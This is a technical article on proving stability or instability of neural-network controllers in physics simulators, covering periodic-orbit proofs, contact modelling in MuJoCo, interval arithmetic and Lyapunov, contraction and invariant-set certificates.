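Cyranka and colleagues claim that their orbits are stable, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. For example, the logistic map with the constant 4 has a two-step orbit between about 0.345 and 0.905. Its multiplier is −4, so each lap makes a small deviation from the orbit four times larger. The orbit is therefore unstable, yet the theorem proves that it exists as easily as it does with the constant 3.2, where the multiplier is 0.16 and the orbit is stable.

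Finding the orbits through forward simulation is good evidence that they are stable, but it isn't conclusive, because Newton's method can move from a simulated trajectory to a nearby unstable orbit.

A proof of stability must show that every multiplier is less than 1 in absolute value. In *On the existence and stabilization of an upper unstable limit cycle*, Bánhelyi, Csendes and Hatvani proved that a damped pendulum obeying x″ = −sin x − 0.1x′ + cos t has a periodic motion near the upright position, with one multiplier between 321.8363 and 321.8368 and the other between 0.0014 and 0.0019. A small error therefore grows about 322-fold in each period. They then designed a motion of the pivot that makes the same orbit stable, and proved that both multipliers have absolute values of about 0.73. The control follows a schedule calculated in advance and involves no neural network.

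Rychlik (2026), in *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis*, proves attraction directly for the simulator map of a two-variable system. The simulator uses Heun's method, which averages the rates of change at the start and end of each step. Simulated trajectories from a whole region converge to a four-step orbit that the original equations don't have. A theorem of this kind would support the stability claim in the 2023 study.

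For the deep cartpole network, the existence proof already encloses the Jacobian of every step, and multiplying 74 of these matrices gives bounds on M. If boxes near the upright position grow by 2.6% per step, as in the earlier estimate for a simple linear rule, the product would be only about seven times wider than a single matrix. For larger systems, the Newton-type theorem can also enclose eigenvalues. Hénot and Takayasu do this by treating an eigenvalue and its eigenvector as the unknowns.

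It may still be hard to determine whether one multiplier is above or below 1. The cartpole orbits needed an adjustable step size, which suggests that the motion at a fixed step is quasi-periodic or nearly so. States then drift along the loop without moving closer together or further apart, so this multiplier is very close to 1. Exact orbits on such a loop usually come in pairs, with one slowly attracting nearby states along the loop and the other slowly repelling them. The proved orbits could be of either kind, even if every nearby trajectory approaches the loop.

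A user mainly needs to know whether the loop as a whole attracts trajectories, since it matters little where the cartpole is on the loop. A theorem about the loop would also cover quasi-periodic motion, so it could hold at the training step of exactly 0.01. *CAPD::DynSys* cites computer-assisted proofs of attracting two-dimensional tori, which are surfaces that quasi-periodic motion can fill, as it can fill a loop.

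## Contacts, clipping and other points where the dynamics are not smooth

The orbit theorem applies only if the simulator map is differentiable everywhere within the radius r* of the numerical orbit. Many simulator maps have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly, and some have jumps, where the output changes abruptly. A ReLU unit has a kink where its input crosses zero. A decision-tree controller jumps from one action to another at the edge of each branch.

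Forward simulation in interval arithmetic handles both, because it requires only an interval that contains every possible output. At a jump, the interval must include the outputs on both sides, so it is wide but still valid.

### An error message that serves as a proof

Cyranka and colleagues wrote their simulator map so that the program stops with an error if an input interval contains any point where the map is undefined or not smooth. If the program evaluates the map over the whole region of radius r* without an error, the map is smooth there, as the theorem requires. If an error occurs, they try again with a smaller radius.

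This check matters for the pendulum formula from Landajuela and colleagues, which divides by cos θ and is therefore undefined when the rod is horizontal. In all ten of its proven orbits, the rod passes horizontal twice per turn. As the rod falls past horizontal, the formula's value switches from a very large negative number to a very large positive one. The torque limit clips these values to −2 and 2, and the jump between them changes the next angular velocity by 0.6 when the step is 0.05 seconds.

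The proofs still succeed because an orbit of the simulator map consists of separate states, which fall on either side of the horizontal position rather than on it. The longest of the ten orbits has 1,870 states, about 0.0034 radians apart on average. A region of radius 10⁻⁴ around each state will usually miss the horizontal position, and a smaller region will almost always miss it.

### How close the nearest kink is

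If all 700 hidden units of the deep cartpole network are ReLUs, its 74-step orbit has 700 × 74 = 51,800 pre-activations (inputs to units), and each must stay away from zero throughout the region of radius r*.

Let K be the number of units times the number of steps. Let ρ be the density of pre-activations near zero, so that a fraction 2ρd of them lies within a small distance d of zero. On average, 2ρdK pre-activations lie within that distance, and the nearest is typically about

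1/(2ρK)

from zero. If the pre-activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, ρ is about 0.4 and the nearest of the 51,800 is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ from zero. Doubling the number of units or steps halves this distance.

The radius r* measures changes in the state, which the network's weights may enlarge. Suppose the interval calculation allows each pre-activation to vary by up to 10r*. For the last column of the table, we also assume that near-zero values occur independently.

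| Radius r* | Average number of units whose interval includes zero | Chance that there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 41 | practically zero |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.4 | 66% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000004 | 99.9996% |

On these assumptions, the study's usual starting radius of 10⁻⁴ would fail for the deep network, but a much smaller one would work. The radius only has to be larger than the proven distance between the numerical orbit and the true one, which can be around 10⁻¹² in double precision, so the range of suitable radii is wide. If K grows tenfold, the upper end of this range falls tenfold, and 3.3 more bits of precision reduce the lower end by the same factor. For a 200-step humanoid gait with the same network, K is 140,000 and the nearest pre-activation is still about 9 × 10⁻⁶ from zero.

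This argument fails if a state lies exactly on a kink, because every region around it then includes the kink. Such a state rarely occurs by chance, but it can occur by design, for example if a rigid foot rests exactly at floor height. A version of the theorem that uses slopes instead of derivatives can still work at a kink. The slope between any two points of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the computer can use the interval [0, 1] for that unit in the Jacobian. The map T in the theorem still brings points closer together if ‖I − AS‖ is less than 1 for every matrix S in the resulting interval Jacobian. If A multiplies errors by up to 20 and the unit at the kink can change the Jacobian by 0.01, the kink adds at most 0.2 to the bound, which usually still leaves it below 1. This method does not work at a jump, because the slope between points on either side can be arbitrarily large.

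### Clipped torques and velocities

A clipped quantity has a kink at each end of its range. Clipping one action over 74 steps therefore adds 148 kinks, which is negligible compared with the 51,800 from the network.

Beyond the kinks the clipped value is constant, which makes a proof easier. The 28-step pendulum orbit includes a state with an angular velocity of exactly 8, the simulator's upper limit. Without clipping, the velocity would have been higher, so small changes to the previous state do not affect it, and the corresponding row of the Jacobian is zero. One of the orbit's two multipliers is therefore exactly zero, and only the other can make the orbit unstable. The theorem fails only if the region contains both states that give a velocity above 8 before clipping and states that give one below 8.

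### What a physics engine computes at each step

Cyranka and colleagues used a closed-form version of the cartpole, which they could rewrite in Julia for interval arithmetic. They say they chose small systems partly because such self-contained simulators are easy to write. The hopper, walker and humanoid don't have formulas this short. MuJoCo simulates them with a long program, which the *Computation* chapter of its documentation divides into 26 stages. Three of the program's tasks matter most for a proof.

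Collision detection finds the pairs of shapes that are closer than a chosen margin. Twenty shapes form 190 pairs, and the engine rules out most of them with quick tests on bounding boxes and spheres. For each remaining pair, it computes a contact point, a distance and the direction in which the surfaces push. For a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) on a flat floor, an exact formula gives up to two contact points. Irregular meshes need an iterative search that stops at a set tolerance.

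The engine then computes the contact forces f. The equation of motion is

Mv̇ + c = τ + Eᵀf,

where M is here the inertia matrix, v̇ the joint accelerations, c the gravitational and velocity-dependent terms, and τ the motor and other applied forces. The matrix E converts joint velocities into velocities at the contact points. The forces are the solution of an optimisation problem, which is to minimise

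½fᵀ(A + R)f + fᵀ(aᵤ − aᵣ)

subject to the rules of friction. Here A = EM⁻¹Eᵀ, aᵤ is the acceleration the contact points would have without contact forces, and aᵣ is the acceleration that a spring and damper at each contact would give them. R is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers that makes every contact slightly soft. It also guarantees that the problem has exactly one solution.

MuJoCo's default solver refines an estimate by Newton's method until the remaining improvement falls below a threshold. The default threshold is 10⁻⁸, according to the documentation of Newton, a separate physics engine that can also use MuJoCo's solver.

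Finally, the engine integrates the accelerations to get the next velocities and positions. MuJoCo offers semi-implicit Euler and several other schemes, but not explicit Euler, which its documentation describes as strictly worse. A tester repeating the 2023 comparison of the two Euler schemes on a walker would therefore have to implement explicit Euler.

### A bouncing mass

A mass that falls onto a floor shows what contact does to an interval. Let the mass be 1 kilogram, its height y, its velocity v and gravity 10. Above the floor its acceleration is −10. When y ≤ 0, MuJoCo's contact law with some illustrative settings gives

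a = 0.9(−20v − 2,500y) − 1,

as long as the floor pushes and doesn't pull. A mass that lands at 1 metre per second stays in contact for about 0.07 seconds and rebounds at roughly half its speed.

Suppose the simulator uses semi-implicit Euler with steps of 0.002 seconds. The velocity is exactly −1, and the height lies between −0.0001 and 0.0001 metres, so the height interval straddles the floor. If the mass is still above the floor, its next velocity is −1.02. If it has touched the floor, its next velocity is between −0.966 and −0.9655. A single interval covering both cases must run from −1.02 to −0.9655, so the velocity interval's width grows from zero to about 0.054 in one step.

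Even if the height is known to within 10⁻¹² metres, the velocity interval is still 0.054 metres per second wide when the height interval straddles the floor, because the simulator map jumps at y = 0. The jump equals 0.9h(20|v| + 10), so halving the step size h halves the jump. In a simulator with rigid bounces that reverse the velocity and halve the speed, the jump would be about 1.5 metres per second at any step size.

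The computer can keep the wide interval or split it at the floor. If it keeps the wide interval, ordinary box arithmetic enlarges the uncertainty further during contact. By the time the mass leaves the floor about 34 steps later, the velocity interval is roughly 0.25 wide, although the true velocities differ by only about 0.03. If it splits the interval, it can follow the two narrow boxes separately. Both are in contact at the next step, so neither needs another split until the mass takes off.

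Splitting takes much more computation when the starting set is wide. If the height is uncertain by 2 centimetres, different parts of the set reach the floor over ten successive steps, which creates about ten boxes. If each of a flat foot's four corners could land at any of ten steps independently, a single footfall would require up to 10,000 boxes. Box-like sets also have to be split again when the foot leaves the ground.

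Contact switches are much less of a problem for a single trajectory or an orbit. At a landing speed of 1 metre per second, the states just before and just after contact are 2 millimetres apart. Over 16 landings and take-offs, the state closest to a switch would typically be about 0.06 millimetres from it, which is far more than the necessary radius. Soft contact also prevents a foot from resting exactly on the threshold. In the example, the mass comes to rest 0.44 millimetres below floor level, safely inside the contact region.

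### Enclosing the contact forces

Running the solver in interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on the contact forces because of dependency error. Newton's method for the square root of 2, which replaces x with (x + 2/x)/2, has the same problem. For x between 1.4 and 1.5, the true results lie between 1.4142 and 1.4167, but interval arithmetic gives [1.367, 1.464], which is about 40 times too wide. More iterations don't remove this error, so the interval hardly narrows even though the method converges quickly in ordinary arithmetic.

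It is easier to let the solver find an approximate answer and then prove that the exact answer is nearby. The engine's optimisation problem can also be written in terms of the accelerations, with a cost that curves upwards at least as strongly as the inertia matrix M. MuJoCo uses this property to decide whether it can skip the iterations altogether. If a is an approximate acceleration, a* the exact one and p the gradient of the cost at a, the property implies

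(a − a*)ᵀM(a − a*) ≤ pᵀM⁻¹p.

A program can rigorously bound the right-hand side with one interval evaluation of the gradient, regardless of how the solver found a. The bound holds for every friction state, so the program doesn't have to determine in advance which contacts stick and which slip, though it still needs the set of active contacts.

Orbit proofs may not need to solve the optimisation problem. If the positions, velocities and accelerations are known, MuJoCo's contact model gives the forces by explicit formulas, treating each contact separately. In an orbit proof, all the states are already unknowns, and with plain semi-implicit Euler integration, two successive velocities determine the acceleration between them. Each equation can therefore set the forces implied by this motion equal to the forces the controller applies. This form is also smooth except where a contact or friction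 force switches, and the region must avoid these further kinks or jumps.

For the bouncing mass at floor height with v = −1, the spring and damper give a target acceleration of 20. A trial acceleration of 17 implies a contact force of 9 × (20 − 17) = 27 newtons. Adding the weight of −10 newtons gives 17, which confirms the trial value without iteration.

### The ideal model and the program

A proof that encloses the exact solution of the optimisation problem applies to an ideal model rather than to the program users run, which stops early, rounds its results and follows extra rules.

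| What the proof encloses | What the theorem describes |
|---|---|
| The exact contact forces | The ideal contact model, advanced in time steps |
| The solver's own iterations and stopping tests, without rounding | MuJoCo's algorithm on an imaginary computer with exact arithmetic |
| The same iterations with all floating-point rounding | The program itself, for one version and one group of settings |
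| The exact forces plus an allowance for early stopping and rounding | Trajectories of both the ideal model and the program |

The program's trajectory can differ significantly from the model's. If the solver stops with its objective 10⁻⁸ above the minimum, the acceleration of a 1-kilogram mass could be wrong by up to 0.00014 metres per second squared, which changes the velocity by about 3 × 10⁻⁷ metres per second in a step of 0.002 seconds. This is a billion times larger than the rounding error in double precision. At the growth rate that Young and Pugeault measured for a walking policy, an error of that size would grow to 1 in fewer than 100 steps. After that, a theorem about the ideal trajectory wouldn't describe the one the program computes.

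Early stopping also makes the solver's stored forces part of the state. MuJoCo starts the solver from the previous step's forces if they give a lower objective value than zero forces. Two runs with identical positions and velocities can give slightly different results if their previous forces differ. An exact orbit of the program would have to repeat these forces as well as the physical state.

Other parts of the program have no physical counterpart. The engine resets the simulation automatically if it detects extremely large values, so a runaway trajectory of the kind found on the cartpole could end in a reset. It normally sets the softness of contacts using an estimate of inertia from the robot's initial pose. Without that estimate, a theorem about the ideal model would describe a slightly different robot. The engine's version also matters, because in September 2026 the developers added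 an integrator that solves the contact problem and advances the state in one operation, and its details may still change.

The fourth kind of proof in the table is probably the most practical for bad trajectories. At each step the computer would add a small interval that covers both early stopping and rounding. The theorem would then apply to any run within those limits, including runs on different machines. However, high precision would no longer keep the boxes thin, because the added interval widens them at every step, so short falls would be easier to prove than long, wandering trajectories.

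This approach can't prove that the program has an exact periodic orbit, because knowing that each step is close to the ideal one doesn't show that the program returns to its starting state. Exact repetition isn't very informative anyway. A computer has finitely many states, so any fixed program that runs forever without outside input must eventually repeat, even if the motion looks chaotic.

The 2023 proofs are also about ideal maps. Cyranka and colleagues searched for trajectories in Python with floating-point numbers, then used Julia to prove results about the exact formulas. For the cartpole, the formulas and the program differ only by rounding and perhaps the order of operations. For a robot in MuJoCo, the contact solver makes the difference much larger.

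### Contact in continuous time

If the bodies are rigid, proofs about the physical laws themselves must also deal with accelerations that can take any of a range of values. Under the usual law of dry friction, the friction force on a sliding foot has a fixed size, but on a foot at rest it can be any sideways force up to that size. A differential inclusion describes such a system by assigning each state a set of possible rates of change instead of a single rate.

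MuJoCo notes that simulations of a single rigid contact can approach a solution of such an inclusion as the time step shrinks, under some assumptions about the forces. With several simultaneous contacts, different ways of shrinking the step can lead to different solutions. A proof that the robot stays upright in every solution would cover whichever one a simulator approaches, but a proof that the robot falls in some solution wouldn't show that a particular simulator produces that fall.

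The 2007 Lohner-type algorithm for control systems and ordinary differential inclusions computes bounds for systems of this general kind. Applying it to a walking robot would still require bounding the contact forces and handling impacts, when rigid bodies change velocity instantly. MuJoCo's soft contacts avoid both instantaneous impacts and the ambiguity in friction, so it is easier to prove results about its ideal model than about rigid contact.

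### Interval analysis of simulators

Simulators written in JAX, a Python framework for fast numerical computing, could automate much of this work. *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) describes a toolbox that breaks a JAX function into basic operations and replaces each with its interval version. The toolbox can also differentiate the function and bound the resulting Jacobian, which the orbit theorem requires. MuJoCo has a JAX version called MJX, and the physics engine Brax also uses JAX, so in principle the same method could convert their simulation steps.

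Contact solvers contain operations that are hard to convert to interval arithmetic. If a loop stops when an error falls below 10⁻⁸ and the error interval runs from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, some values in the interval require the loop to stop and others require it to continue. Selecting the nearest pair of points has the same problem when the distance intervals of two pairs overlap. The toolbox's tighter bounds also assume a differentiable function, so they don't apply across a contact switch. For orbit proofs, using the explicit contact formulas would avoid the solver's loop.

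The toolbox's main advantage is speed. Harapanahalli and colleagues bounded the motion of a vehicle with four state variables and a neural controller after dividing the set of starting states into 1,296 boxes. With Euler steps, this took 11.1 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.2 seconds on a graphics card, while the team's previous software took 55.8 seconds. The boxes created by contact switches could also be processed in parallel, although each box would take far more computation for a humanoid.

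In their other example, a planned torque and linear feedback swing up a pendulum. This example, like the team's numpy toolbox, doesn't bound rounding errors. Neither example involves contact.

The 2026 verification competition and the stability theorems of Olkin and colleagues also do not cover legged locomotion with foot impacts. None of these works contains a proof for a standard locomotion benchmark, not even for the hopper, which has 14 state variables.

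## Certificates that do not follow trajectories

In some proofs about a controller, a computer checks one condition at every state in a region instead of following trajectories. A general theorem then gives a conclusion about every trajectory that starts in that region, however long it lasts. Engineers call a function or set that satisfies such a condition a certificate. Unlike most certificates, which prove that a controller works, the proofs by Cyranka and colleagues show that controllers fail.

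### Four kinds of certificate

A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that is zero at the target ŝ and positive everywhere else. It must fall at every step:

V(g(s)) < V(s) for every state s ≠ ŝ in the region,

where g is the simulator map. If the motion follows a differential equation ds/dt = f(s) instead, the condition is ∇V(s)·f(s) < 0. The region is usually a bounded set of the form V(s) ≤ ρ, which no trajectory can leave because V never rises. Every trajectory that starts in it then converges to the target.

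The pendulum under the complexity-9 formula is a small example. The linear approximation derived earlier near the upright position has the Lyapunov function V = 28.3θ² + 6θω + ω². One step changes V by about −0.75θ² − 0.03θω − 0.08ω², which is negative unless θ and ω are both zero. This short calculation proves convergence for the linear approximation, although axis-aligned boxes around the same motion grew by 1.3% per step even without dependency error.

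A contraction metric proves that trajectories approach one another. It is a symmetric matrix M(s) that measures the distance between a state and a close neighbour s + δ as √(δᵀMδ), which must be positive for every nonzero δ. If J is the Jacobian of f, Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along a trajectory and c is a positive constant, the condition is

MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM ⪯ 0,

where "⪯ 0" means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The distance between two trajectories then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), as long as both trajectories and the shortest path between them stay in the region. The condition doesn't mention a target, so it also suits a robot that has to follow a moving reference.

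A forward-invariant polytope is a set with flat faces that no trajectory leaves. For a face defined by h·s ≤ b, invariance requires h·f(s) ≤ 0 at every state on that face, so the motion there never points outwards. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) illustrates this with a mass with position x and velocity v. No axis-aligned box around the origin is invariant, because the mass is moving outwards at the corner where x and v are both largest, whatever force acts on it. Adding the limit |x + v| ≤ 1 to the box |x| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1 cuts off that corner. With an acceleration of −2x − 3v, the velocity is then at most 0 on the face x = 1, the acceleration is at most −1 on the face v = 1, and x + v falls at a rate of 2 on the face x + v = 1. The opposite faces follow by symmetry.

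A Hamilton-Jacobi value function gives the smallest safety margin along the trajectory from each state. Let ℓ(s) be the margin at state s, such as the height of a robot's torso minus 0.8 metres. Then

V₀(s) = ℓ(s) and V_N₊₁(s) = min{ℓ(s), V_N(g(s))},

so V_N(s) is the smallest margin over the next N steps. In continuous time this becomes the equation ∂V/∂t = min{0, ∇V·f}, where t is the length of the run. If ℓ(s) is ‖ŝ − s‖ − ε, then V_N(s) is positive exactly when the trajectory from s is a persistent solution, so an exact value function would identify all of them. Engineers often let the equation choose the best action at each state, which shows what any controller could achieve. To analyse a particular neural controller, they have to fix the action to the network's output.

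### From many steps to many boxes

To check a certificate, the computer divides the region into boxes, bounds the condition on each one, and records only whether it holds there. No box becomes the input to another step, so wrapping error cannot compound.

Dependency error still occurs within a single evaluation. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) illustrates this with a system with one state variable. If M = Θ², the left side of the contraction condition is 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c)). With c = 0.5, Θ in [0.5, 1], its rate of change Θ̇ in [−2, −1.5] and J in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic on this factored form gives [−5, 0], which proves contraction. Multiplying out the brackets first gives the wider interval [−5.75, 1.5], which is inconclusive. The paper's method uses a matrix version of the factored form.

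Computation time now depends mainly on the number of boxes, which grows exponentially with the state dimension on a uniform grid. The times in the table are based on an assumed rate of a million boxes per second.

| Intervals per axis | 4 state variables | 6 state variables | 12 state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 (0.01 seconds) | 1 million (1 second) | 10¹² (12 days) |
| 20 | 160,000 (0.2 seconds) | 64 million (1 minute) | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ (130 years) |
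| 100 | 100 million (100 seconds) | 10¹² (12 days) | 10²⁴ (32 billion years) |

The grid must be finer when the condition holds by a smaller margin. The error of a linear bound shrinks roughly with the square of the box's width. If V falls by only a quarter as much per step, the boxes have to be half as wide, which multiplies their number by 16 in four dimensions, 64 in six and 4,096 in twelve. V doesn't fall at all at the target, so a box that contains the target can't pass a test that requires a strict decrease, and verifiers usually leave out a small region around it.

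Standard Hamilton-Jacobi solvers store the value function on a grid over the state space. With 100 points per axis in double precision, the grid takes 0.8 gigabytes in four dimensions and 8 terabytes in six. The result is also an approximation, so a proof needs a bound on the error between grid points.

Branch and bound can use far fewer boxes than a uniform grid. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues describes a rule that splits the variable with the largest product of interval width and coefficient in the linear bound, so variables that hardly affect the condition can stay unsplit. The verifier accepts only box-shaped regions, while a Lyapunov condition usually applies inside a curved set V(s) ≤ ρ. The property to prove is therefore that, at every state in a box containing this set, either V(s) exceeds ρ or V decreases.

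### Formal proofs with 10 and 56 state variables

In their contraction study, Harapanahalli and colleagues train a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables: three positions, three velocities, three angles and the thrust. The controller sets the rates at which the thrust and angles change. One network computes the control action and another computes the metric. Both have two hidden layers of 32 units. They start training on a region 1% of the intended width and enlarge it each time the bounds prove contraction. The final region extends 10 units either side of zero in each position and 5 in each velocity, and allows roll and pitch of up to 22.5 degrees. Training and verification together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

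The program split only roll and pitch, into ten intervals each, so the proof needed only 100 boxes. A uniform grid with ten intervals per axis would have ten billion. Splitting only two variables was possible because the quadrotor's accelerations depend only on thrust, roll and pitch, three of the ten variables.

Each box still requires a test in which the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of variables. Interval bounds give a 10 × 10 matrix of ranges, and the program must show that every matrix within those ranges satisfies the condition. Testing every combination of upper and lower ends would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks. An older theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. For the humanoid's 54 variables, even the reduced test would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ checks per box.

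The theorem proves contraction inside the region but not that trajectories stay there, and the controller's commands have no limit. The contraction rate is 0.1 per second, and the metric can weight some directions 50 times as heavily as others. The Euclidean distance between two trajectories could therefore first grow by a factor of up to √50, or about 7, and the guaranteed bound doesn't fall below the starting distance until after about 20 seconds.

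This also limits the tracking guarantee. In its simplest form, the guarantee requires a ball around the reference trajectory to stay inside the region, and it covers only starts in a ball about 7 times smaller. Because roll and pitch are limited to 0.39 radians, the smaller ball has a radius of at most 0.056, measured across all ten variables together. The team also simulated 100 starts drawn from the whole region. Some trajectories left the region, but the controller brought them back to the reference. These wider results come from sampling and are not part of the proof.

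The polytope method works in much higher dimensions. Harapanahalli and Coogan use it to certify an invariant set for a line of 28 vehicles with 56 state variables, a position and a velocity for each. The guarantee holds as long as each vehicle's acceleration stays within 10% of the commanded value. Each vehicle uses a copy of the same network, with three hidden layers of 32 units.

For this system, the computer checks 168 faces without having to divide up the interior. It narrows the ranges on each face by combining the limits. In the moving-mass example, x = 1 and x + v ≤ 1 together imply v ≤ 0. Training took 7 seconds for 8 state variables and 1,040 seconds for 56, after setup times of 36 and 478 seconds. Training time therefore grew as roughly the 2.6th power of the dimension, while the size of a grid grows exponentially with dimension.

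The vehicles are much easier to analyse than a legged robot with as many variables. Each network receives measurements from at most three vehicles. The vehicles also exert no forces on one another, whereas a robot's limbs do, and contact with the ground couples the limbs further.

The certified sets can also be small. On a segway with three state variables, the certified volume was 0.00152, about a hundredth of the 0.158 that FI-ODE, a rival method, achieved. Training took 150 seconds including setup, compared with 2,758 for FI-ODE. Both certificates are formal, but an invariant set guarantees that the segway stays inside the set without guaranteeing that it settles.

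### Where formal verification gives way to sampling

Lyapunov functions can prove convergence, but the evidence becomes weaker as the dimension rises. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together for systems with 2 to 12 state variables. The goal is a large region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target.

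They use a theorem by Vladimir Zubov about a function W that is 0 at the target and rises to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. Inside the region it satisfies

∇W·f = −Ψ(1 − W),

where Ψ is positive everywhere except at the target. An ordinary Lyapunov function may cover only part of the region of attraction, while W describes all of it. The first stage of training fits a network to this equation, using states from inside and outside the current estimate of the region. It also enlarges the training area to include the full paths of trajectories that converge. In the second stage, the program searches for states where the function fails to decrease and retrains both networks to remove them.

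The team checked the results with an attempted formal proof in α,β-CROWN, a gradient-based search for violations, and simulated trajectories from random starts. The table lists the strongest check that each system passed.

| System | State dimension | Strongest check passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and three other small systems | 2 | Formal proof, 3 to 4 seconds | Every trajectory in the region reaches a small set around the target |
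| Cartpole | 4 | Formal proof, 21 hours | Same as above |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Formal proof, 2.4 days | No trajectory leaves one particular set |
| Two other planar aircraft | 6 | Search for violations | None found |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | A million simulated trajectories | All converged |

dReal, a general solver for nonlinear inequalities, took between 114 and 39,265 seconds on the two-dimensional systems and returned no answer on the cartpole. α,β-CROWN was a large improvement, but its running time rose from seconds in two dimensions to most of a day in four.

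The planar quadrotor's proof covers only a thin shell, where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. V decreases throughout the shell, so no trajectory can cross it outwards. The proof does not rule out a trajectory that circles the target forever in the region the shell encloses. On the 12-dimensional quadrotor, longer searches still often found states where V failed to decrease, so the certificate was faulty.

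Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the product ∇V·f. Both factors vary across a box, and linear bounds on their product are loose unless the box is small. The study also shows that simulation is much weaker evidence than proof. After only the first stage of training, the cartpole controllers passed every trajectory test, but none passed formal verification or even the search for violations.

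Smaller networks and regions make six-dimensional proofs possible. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) used α,β-CROWN to verify convergence for a planar quadrotor with the same physical constants and thrust limits. Its controller has layers of only eight units, and the certified region has a volume of about 114. The unverified region in the Zubov study has an average volume of 6.6 million, making it about six times as wide per dimension on average. Part of the difference in difficulty may come from verifying a simulator map with explicit Euler steps of 0.05 seconds rather than a differential equation.

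Long and colleagues also relax the Lyapunov condition. V may rise for a few steps as long as a weighted average over the next M steps is lower than its present value:

(1/M)[σ₁V(s₁) + … + σ_M V(s_M)] < V(s₀),

where the weights σᵢ aren't negative and average at least 1. With M = 3 instead of 1, the certified volume for a pendulum rose from 43 to 90, while the quadrotor's rose only from 103 to 114. Verification took longer because the computer had to bound several copies of the controller and physics at once, which brings back some of the compounding that a single-step condition avoids.

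### Controllers trained without a certificate

All these formal proofs concern controllers trained together with their certificates. If a proof fails during training, the program can change the controller until the proof succeeds. Cyranka and colleagues instead analyse a finished controller, which they can't adjust to make a proof easier.

Long and colleagues also study controllers that are already trained, including SAC policies for the pendulum and cartpole. Reinforcement learning often produces a second network that estimates the future reward from each state. They add a correction network to this estimate and train the sum to satisfy the relaxed Lyapunov condition, with M = 15 for the pendulum and 20 for the cartpole. The condition held at all 10,000 states they sampled for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cartpole. They write in the abstract that the method "successfully certifies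 the stability" of these policies, but they checked the condition only at sampled states and did not formally verify it. They acknowledge that formally verifying such policies with their learned weights remains difficult.

The samples also left out a ball around the target, with a radius of 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cartpole. In the proved orbits of the deep cartpole network, the combined speed of cart and pole has a root-mean-square value between 0.4 and 0.5. An oscillation slightly smaller than this could fit inside the excluded ball, so the test could miss the kind of orbit that the 2023 study found.

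A certificate for a differential equation doesn't automatically apply to its simulator either. For example, suppose a mass on a lightly damped spring has acceleration −x − 0.005v. The exact motion dies away, which can be proved with a Lyapunov function. But in a simulator that uses explicit Euler steps of 0.01, the oscillation grows by about 0.0025% per step, because the scheme adds energy faster than the damping removes it. The contraction, polytope and Zubov results are about differential equations, while the 2023 theorems are about simulator maps.

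None of the certified systems makes contact with the ground. A Lyapunov condition for a simulator map contains no derivatives, so in principle a verifier could check it across a contact switch by bounding the outcomes with and without contact. The contraction condition includes a Jacobian, which doesn't exist at a jump.

### Certificates and proved orbits

A proved periodic orbit rules out a Lyapunov function on any region that contains it. If the orbit passes through s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ and returns to s₀, then V would have to satisfy V(s₀) > V(s₁) > … > V(s₀), which is impossible. The relaxed condition also fails, because at the state on the orbit where V is lowest, all later values are at least as high, so their weighted average can't be lower.

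An orbit also rules out contraction on any region that contains it, because the distance between two of its states returns to its original value after each period. For a simulator map, this argument also requires the region to contain the shortest paths between the orbit's states. An orbit can lie entirely inside an invariant set, so it rules out only those sets that contain some of its states but not others.

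These conclusions apply only to the system in the orbit proof. The proofs for the deep cartpole network use adjusted step sizes, so its orbits don't rule out a Lyapunov function at the step size used in training. A certificate that excludes a small set around the target also remains possible if the orbit lies inside that set.

Persistent solutions rule out less, because a finite trajectory may still reach the target later. They contradict a certificate only if it guarantees a rate of convergence. For example, if V falls by at least 2% per step, it drops to a thousandth of its starting value within 342 steps. No such certificate can cover the starting state of a trajectory that stays above that level for 1,000 steps.

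Failure to find a certificate doesn't prove that a bad orbit exists. The network for V may be too small, the region too large or the bounds too loose. Long and colleagues give an example with one state variable, sₖ₊₁ = 2sₖ + uₖ, where the controller minimises the sum of s² + u² over all future steps with discount factor γ. This controller stabilises the system whenever γ is greater than 1/3. A standard method builds a Lyapunov function by adding a quadratic term to the controller's expected future cost, but it works only when γ is above 0.809. Averaging over two steps lowers this limit to 0.623.

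At γ = 0.5, neither version finds a certificate, even though the controller multiplies s by about 0.72 at every step, which makes s² a Lyapunov function. The 12-dimensional quadrotor may be a similar case, since a state where a particular V rises means that V is flawed, but not necessarily that the controller is. Establishing a permanent failure of this kind therefore requires an orbit proof, and excluding one requires a certificate.

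### Guarantees from learned models and samples

Weaker methods, such as *MORALS* (2024) by Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, reach higher dimensions. *MORALS* trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into a few numbers, and learns how those numbers change over time. It divides the compressed (latent) space into cells and draws an arrow from each cell to every cell the state could reach next. The resulting graph shows where trajectories may settle and which cells lead there. The number of cells depends on the compressed dimension rather than the original one, so the method could analyse data from a 67-dimensional humanoid and a 96-dimensional three-fingered robot hand.

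Its topological conclusions apply to the learned model, and nothing bounds the difference between that model and the robot. The compression can also map different states to the same point, so an orbit in the full state space could look like a state at rest. For the robot, the result is an unproven prediction that can be tested on new trajectories.

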